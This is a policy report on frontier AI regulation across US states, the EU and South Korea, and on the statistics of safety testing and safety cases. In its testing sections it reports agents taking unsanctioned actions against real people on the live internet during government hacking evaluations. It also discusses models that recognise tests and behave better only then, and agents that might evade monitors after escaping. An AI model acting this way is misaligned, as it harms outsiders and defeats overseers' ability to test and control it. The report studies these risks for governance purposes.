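The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone might not qualify, unless it also deceived its developer.

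Suppose a developer's engineers learn that an AI agent has escaped their control, interfered with a clinic's equipment and injured a patient. The developer must report the incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. If the agent still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the risk.

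The three states' deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York allows 72 hours from either that point or a formal "determination", so a developer there could argue that the 72 hours didn't start until a committee had met.

The EU's Code of Practice instead sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer could therefore take 15 days to report the patient's injury, but would have five days to report the theft if the agent had also stolen its own model weights.

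### Who checks

In California and New York, a large developer mostly reports on itself. The state can compare the developer's documents with each other and read incident reports, but neither law requires the developer to hire an auditor. New York at least creates an office to do this review and charges developers for its costs. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which usually supervises banks and insurers.

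Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois will be the only one of the three states to require independent audits. A large developer must have an outside auditor examine its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

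Each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, and may bar the auditor from taking notes or copies where secrecy requires it. The audit covers compliance with the law, not the safety of the model. An auditor who thought the framework far too weak could still report that the developer had "substantially complied" with it. But the auditor would notice if the developer had promised a test and never run it, while a state official reading only the published documents might miss this.

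Employees are another check. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, in almost the same words, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois channel as going further. California has stronger protection against retaliation. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that covered employees there can sue an employer that punishes them for speaking up and recover their lawyers' fees. New York's act has no whistleblower protection.

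In California, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft of California's bill set the limit at $10 million, and legislators also narrowed the incidents a developer must report and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in turnover, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

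### South Korea's order before the fine

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers "high-performance" systems, those above the government's compute threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life and report on how they do so. Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" uses, which include health care, nuclear safety, hiring and loans, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law's opening articles. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall into both groups, in which case both sets of rules apply.

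The law also covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists the thresholds above which these companies must appoint a local representative, including a million daily users in the country.

When an operator neglects its safety duties, the science ministry first investigates and orders it to suspend or correct the conduct. The ministry can fine the operator only if it ignores the order, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists only two other grounds for a fine, which are failing to give users notice about AI and failing to appoint a required local representative. A large company could easily pay any of these fines. A suspension order would be much more serious,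 because the company would lose its Korean revenue while the order was in force.

The ministry has also put off most investigations and fines. The US International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year in 2026, with exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the period "multi-year" and reports that the ministry wanted an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

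### The duties side by side

| Law | Binds | What it must assess | What it must publish | Deadline for serious incidents | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | An entry in an EU database for most listed uses; accuracy figures go to customers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Often the provider itself, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
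| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Summaries, where necessary | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Outside evaluators in most cases; the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Framework; report on each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | State officials, from documents and reports | $1 million per violation |
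| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
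| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Operators of high-performance systems | Risks throughout the system's life | Nothing under Article 32 | None in the Act | Science ministry | 30 million won, after an ignored order |

### Voluntary testing by the US government

None of the three state laws provides for government testing of a model before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for such testing, but only for developers that agree to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach to AI.

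The order told agencies to develop classified benchmarks for a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can ask during development whether a model is likely to qualify. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement.

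Because the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, which it called "government overreach".

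A developer that declines to participate therefore breaks no rule and faces no fine under the order. Mondaq still considers participation nearly mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage the developer's reputation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that refused a voluntary test could reasonably worry about a similar demand after release, when complying would cost far more.

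Participation also carries risks. The Congressional Research Service expects developers to face probing questions about a model's design and training data, and warns that files containing these details could attract hackers. It adds that major developers may stay out, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) instead emphasises how much the order sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks. If Congress ever made the tests compulsory, people to run them would already be in place.

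Two related measures have more force, though neither creates a general safety duty. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This addresses misuse but does little about an AI agent that breaks in without anyone intending it. A presidential memorandum issued three days later directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum binds only the agencies, but they can write the same words into contracts, and a supplier that broke such a contract could be sued.

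### A process, a result or the developer's own promise

Most of the duties in Article 9 require companies to follow a process. An authority can check fairly easily whether a company identified risks, set thresholds and ran tests, and it can do so before an accident. But a company can complete every step badly. For example, it could fill in a risk register with 400 entries without assessing any of the risks carefully.

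A rule that requires a result comes closer to what the public wants. It works well for frequent, measurable failures, such as wrong answers from a medical chatbot, but badly for catastrophes, because the regulator could prove a breach only after the catastrophe had happened, unless it relied on a forecast.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer that released a model despite alarming test results could have broken that rule before anyone was hurt, although a court would first have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. The text that replaced it in March 2026 has no such ban. The White House Accord's clause on hacking also promises a result, but no regulator can enforce it.

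The American states chose a third design, in which the developer writes a safety framework and the law penalises it for breaking its own rules. One advantage is that the developer knows its models better than any legislature does and can revise its tests in a week. Its rules can also be far more precise than a statute's. If a developer commits in its framework to a shutdown test before every release, the attorney general can check compliance by asking for the test record.

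The same precision discourages developers from making strong promises, because a developer that promises monthly tests can be fined for missing one, while it is almost impossible to show that a rival broke a promise to test "as appropriate". A developer can also change its promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on. That may be true, but an outsider who had relied on the pledge could do nothing about the change.

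The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic had published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. But the Californian law would have allowed the same revision to a statutory framework. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and it doesn't need approval. It could therefore drop its pledge on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the new version and its justification on 31 March. A prosecutor could argue that the old version still bound the developer at release, though the statute doesn't settle the point. If the developer published the change before releasing the model, it would not break its pledge.

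The Illinois audit would not prevent this, because the auditor checks compliance with whatever framework is in force. The EU is better protected, since a signatory that weakened its framework would still have to satisfy Article 55. An American state could get some of the same protection by barring a developer from relying on a weaker rule in its framework until, say, 60 days after publishing it. The attorney general and the developer's employees and customers would then have time to object before the rule took effect.

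### Liability after the event

A fourth route is to let injured people sue. The New York and Illinois laws expressly deny a private right to sue for a breach, and California's reserves civil penalties for the state attorney general. But all three leave other legal duties in place, so injured people can still bring ordinary claims.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's patient records. In an ordinary American negligence case, the clinic would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused the loss. The developer might blame the company that deployed the agent, a defence that New York's act expressly preserves. The clinic's best evidence could be the developer's published framework. If the developer promised a shutdown test there but nobody ran it, a jury might well find the developer careless. A duty that only the attorney general can enforce may therefore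 still help a private claimant.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only natural persons can claim, so the directive would help a patient harmed by the loss of the records but not the clinic.

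Liability gives developers an incentive that doesn't depend on a regulator's choice of tests, but the incentive weakens for the largest disasters. For example, a company worth $10 billion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth it for society but not for the shareholders. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell enough coverage. Preventive duties are therefore most valuable for the catastrophes that the state laws try to address.

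### Cost, vagueness and federal preemption

Critics object that compliance costs money and favours established companies. This objection is stronger for the EU's high-risk rules, which can apply to a start-up with 12 employees, than for the American laws, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $2 million a year, it would take less than 0.4% of such a company's revenue. Developers may also put the required information in the model documentation they already publish.

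California's legislature found that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The main change under the law is that a developer can no longer abandon its framework without telling anyone, and it risks a penalty if it breaks the framework or lies about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The companies' support is weak evidence about the bill's merits. They may think audits are good policy, or they may support the bill because they can afford auditors more easily than a new competitor can.

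The complaint about vagueness has more substance. Developers can't be sure what "appropriate" accuracy, "material" risk or "substantial" compliance means. Courts apply words like "reasonable" to doctors and drivers every day, as defenders of such terms usually point out, but they have decided thousands of cases about careless drivers and hardly any about frontier developers. For some years, then, developers will have to rely on cautious lawyers' interpretations. Technical standards could shorten that period. Until they exist, the clearest duties are modest ones, such as the 72-hour report.

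An act of Congress could override all three state laws, though an executive order can't repeal them. The White House has asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing for one national policy instead of 50. SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he responded that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, also justified SB 53 by the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

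So far the patchwork is less of a burden than the number of laws suggests. The three texts share most of their definitions, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will meet the strictest version of those duties everywhere. California and New York can also accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict, and Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole act if they include equivalent audits. The voluntary audits in the White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify, because the Accord is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document.

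California and Illinois both forbid their cities to regulate frontier developers, which suggests that they, too, see a problem with having too many regulators.

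## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

The EU and American state laws that require developers to test their systems or assess their risks don't specify how many tests are enough. A statistician can calculate the number for a simple product, but the calculation is much less reliable for AI agents. Checking for the rarest disasters would take more tests than anyone could run.

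### What a clean test proves

In the earlier example, a rule required that fewer than one in 10,000 of a medical chatbot's answers endanger a patient. If a laboratory asks the chatbot 1,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers, that is only weak evidence that it meets the rule. A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 on average, ten times the limit, would still have a 37% chance of passing the test.

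If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The laboratory wants to rule out any failure rate so high that a clean result would have been unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. It therefore solves

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

and for small p the answer is close to p = 3/n. After 1,000 clean answers, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in 1,000. To support a rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean answers.

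Engineers who build emergency shutdown equipment already work with limits like this. They assign the equipment a "safety integrity level" based on how often it is allowed to fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the four levels, and the formula gives the number of failure-free trials needed for each.

| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted chance of failure on demand | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
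|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials the chatbot needs from 30,000 to about 47,000. Even a chatbot that is twice as safe as the rule requires, failing once in 20,000 answers, has only a 22% chance of answering 30,000 questions without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, it would have to be nearly 30 times as safe as the rule requires.

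A bad product can also pass by chance. A chatbot right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if its maker commissioned 14 tests with fresh questions and filed only the best result, the chatbot would have a better than even chance of approval. A regulator that relies on such tests should make companies register each one before it starts.

### Why agents strain the assumptions

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, the trials resemble real use, and the examiners notice every failure. All four conditions are doubtful for AI agents.

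If the 30,000 questions are 300 medical cases, each worded in 100 ways, a chatbot that handles one wording of a case will probably handle the others. In the worst case, the laboratory has learned only as much as it would from 300 trials, and can support only the claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100. METR found a similar pattern with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers therefore learn much less from running the same task six times than from running six different tasks.

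Developers also change their products often. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its chatbot every month has to restart its testing from zero each time, unless it can show that the update didn't affect the answers that matter for safety.

Examiners can also miss dangerous answers. If they miss one in five, the laboratory needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. A doctor who spent two minutes on each of 30,000 answers would need 1,000 hours, and an agent's record can be far longer than a chatbot's answer. METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, partly because people have to check runs in which the agent may have cheated. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take seven months to more than a year, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

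### Reliability over long tasks

The agent in the earlier example, which gets each step right 99% of the time, would complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.95% of its steps right, and an examiner would need to see it complete nearly 6,000 steps without an error to support that figure. The calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, but some mistakes, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, can't be corrected.

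METR avoids counting steps by measuring success on whole tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

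In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts at least 16 hours. For an 80% success rate, the estimate dropped to about three hours. Even one failure in five is far too many for a hospital or a power grid.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on its choice of method. A rough extrapolation, using a logistic curve through the two Mythos figures on a logarithmic scale of task length, puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes. If the chance of failure per hour of task were constant, the 16-hour figure alone would imply about 14 minutes. Neither estimate is reliable, but both are far shorter than 16 hours.

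METR also warns against reading too much into the 16-hour estimate. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. METR therefore calls measurements in this range "unstable" and doesn't give precise estimates above 16 hours.

The tasks are unusually tidy. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the measure's limits that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when tasks required a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. A regulator couldn't infer from the Mythos result that the model was fit to process insurance claims for 16 hours, or even three.

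Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicted. Work inside two AI companies is closer to ordinary use than a test suite is, though it is not typical of the whole economy.

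METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results and describes the capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". The November update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This kind of test needs human judges, so it is closer to real work but slower and harder to repeat thousands of times.

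### Ten runs out of 122

A July 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, shows how much depends on the conditions of a test. AISI gave seven models hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet directed at real people and organisations. A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt, and the investigation found no real-world harm.

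Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. But the average combines very different models, as the institute's counts show.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval, if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
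| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The 8.2% figure would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and lower if it had left the model out. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence about any one of them. If one of those models had nine runs, the upper limit for that model alone would be about 30%.

The runs also weren't independent. Some agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left for them, so one agent's conduct made similar conduct by others more likely. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals, though nobody can say by how much.

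None of these percentages measures how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't thought it needed to. It found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The rate for the public could therefore be far lower, but customers use agents much more often than AISI does. Even at a rate 1,000 times lower, or about one run in 12,000, a service that handled a million agent tasks a day would have about 80 such cases daily.

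The tests show that agents can attack outsiders without anyone asking them to. After one such run, a developer would have to withdraw any claim that its agent would never do this, but 122 clean runs could not have proved the claim.

AISI discovered the problem only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring for this evaluation. The institute is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour, which may have gone unnoticed in some tests that examiners recorded as clean.

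### When more tests don't help

Software engineers worked out the limits of testing decades before AI agents existed. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the target is typically less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, an examiner would need three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 34 years.

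Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if an examiner knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about 50%. They also found that neither experience with similar products nor a good development process could provide enough extra evidence to support claims of ultrahigh dependability.

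Their point about similar products matters for AI because each new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. AISI had judged that the risk of giving earlier models internet access was acceptable, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. Years of clean results with weaker models gave little indication of the risk from Mythos 5.

An examiner can't release a system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to test for something milder, such as a forbidden action in a simulated network, and then judge how often the milder event would lead to the severe one. Running more simulations gives a better estimate of how often the milder event happens, but it doesn't make that judgement any less uncertain.

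Models that recognise tests are the hardest problem, and Bengio and colleagues found that they had become more common. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so regulators could have repeated the same laboratory test for years without finding out. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model might learn in training to behave differently during tests without its developer knowing.

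Suppose that a model takes a dangerous action in one real task in 1,000 but never does so when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Its failure rate in testing will be one in 20,000. The model has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, in which case the examiner will conclude that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. Its failure rate in real use is ten times that limit. If the model couldn't recognise tests, it would have practically no chance of passing. A million more trials of the same kind would bring the examiner's estimate closer to one in 20,000 rather than the real rate of one in 1,000.

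A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as fictional. The software developer Willison quotes the technical report on the July tests, in which AISI's investigators wrote that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people". Their evidence on this is mixed. If the agent thought the internet was part of an exercise, it might behave better with real customers, but if it knew the people were real, the finding is more serious.

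Examiners can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records from ordinary use. They can also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI has proposed that developers track this rate and set a level at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tracking it should help as long as the recognition leaves some trace, for instance in the model's written reasoning.

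### Safety cases

If tests alone can't show whether a system is safe, a developer can combine them with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries, where regulators often require a safety case before approving a system.

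A safety case starts with a claim, such as "agents in this training run will not attack outside systems". The developer divides it into smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence. These might be that training hasn't rewarded such attacks, that the isolated environment would contain an agent that tried one, and that monitors would stop an agent that got out.

Using several safeguards is attractive partly because it can reduce the amount of testing needed. If each of three safeguards fails once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. An examiner would need about 300 trials without a failure for each safeguard, or 900 in total, compared with three million to test the combined failure rate directly.

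But the saving depends on the two safeguards failing independently. An agent skilled enough to escape its environment may also be skilled enough to avoid the monitor. If the monitor fails half the time after an escape, the combined failure rate is one in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to backup software in 1993. Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm this at the required reliability.

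On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. The proposal covers training but not the deployment of the finished model to the public or to OpenAI's own staff.

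The most useful parts of the proposal may be the rules about people. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument, and the developer must have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the argument.

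In 2025, more than a year before this proposal, Khlaaf and Myers West criticised how AI companies use safety cases. They argue that a proper safety case shows that a system meets a risk limit already set by someone other than the developer. Under Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, the safety case was a way to set the limit. A developer that sets its own limit after seeing what its safeguards can achieve will nearly always meet it.

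They also object that companies make claims such as "not causing large-scale catastrophe" without defining "catastrophe" or giving a probability. They consider it impossible to show that a general-purpose model is safe in the abstract, because a safety case has to specify a use and an environment. The same model could be acceptable for drafting letters but not for choosing military targets.

The objection about uses is strong for products that thousands of businesses will adapt, but weaker for a training run, where the developer controls the environment and can describe it exactly. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss fears about models acting on their own as speculative, which is hard to defend after the incidents of July 2026. Their central complaint still holds, because OpenAI can follow its whole procedure without anyone outside the company deciding how much risk is too much.

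OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. Apollo will examine claims about issues such as whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's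 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Outside assessors make it harder for a developer to overlook evidence against its claim that a system is safe, but they can't tell it whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious escape is acceptable.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Nuclear and aviation regulators have answered this question with numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life, and a far lower target for designers. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death.

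In aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as less than once in a billion flight hours. For software, regulators require stricter development and checking where a failure would do the most damage. They don't ask manufacturers to prove the billion-hour figure by testing, which Butler and Finelli showed to be infeasible. A numerical limit can therefore guide a system of rules even when nobody can measure compliance directly.

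AI rules mostly set their standards with adjectives, such as the OECD's "unreasonable" risk and the EU's "appropriate" accuracy. The EU's code of practice lets each signatory decide what level of risk is acceptable. The three American state laws put numbers on the size of a catastrophe but describe its probability only as "material", so a developer can't tell whether a chance of one in 100 or one in a million would count as material.

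A limit on each person's risk wouldn't be enough for AI. If a system had one chance in a million each year of killing 100,000 people in a country of 50 million, the average person's risk of dying from it would be one in 500 million a year, far below Starr's upper limit. Many people would still object more to that system than to one that killed a single person every ten years, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Starr distinguished individual risk from societal risk, which concerns events with many deaths, and observed that democracies use both when they set limits.

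He also thought that in a democracy an engineer's role ends with estimating the risk, and that the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's leaders now say something similar about superintelligence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and want society to set those limits. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level of capability.

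Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. They suggest measuring capability partly by "perplexity", which indicates how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Even with a perfect measure and a limit on capability, society would still have to decide what risk of disaster to accept at each level.

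The best argument against numerical limits is that they can encourage false precision. A developer that has to show a risk below one in a million can adjust its assumptions until the calculation produces that answer, and the result looks more scientific than a claim that the risk is "reasonable". The danger is greatest for catastrophes, where the estimate depends mostly on judgement.

For common failures, such as dangerous medical answers, a legislature could set a numerical limit on the failure rate and require enough registered trials to show that the system meets it. For catastrophes, it could set a maximum probability as a target, require a safety case explaining how the developer estimated the probability, and give a public authority the power to reject that case. The authority would often have to decide on weak evidence, but the decision would no longer be left to a developer that wants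 to release the model.

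## How can standards research reduce the risks?

A technical standard can turn a vague legal word such as "appropriate" into a test that two inspectors would carry out in the same way. Someone has to invent that test first, and this hasn't happened yet for much of what people fear from advanced AI. Writing standards is slow even for ordinary products, and in 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI Act partly because the supporting standards weren't ready.

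### How a committee makes a standard

National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, appoint experts to an international or European committee. The experts write a draft, the committee circulates it for comment, and the national bodies vote on it. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each participating country has one vote. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. European voting gives larger countries more weight. A new standard commonly takes about three years.

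Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to develop European AI standards. The organisations together consist of 34 national bodies, according to Euronews (2025). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 under development. One of the published documents sets competence requirements for "professional AI ethicists", so the number of documents is a poor measure of progress on safety.

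Nobody has to follow a standard, but in the EU doing so can bring a legal advantage. The European Commission set out the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission requests a standard to support a particular law.
2. The committee drafts it and the national bodies approve it.
3. The Commission checks it against the law.
4. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

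From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers.

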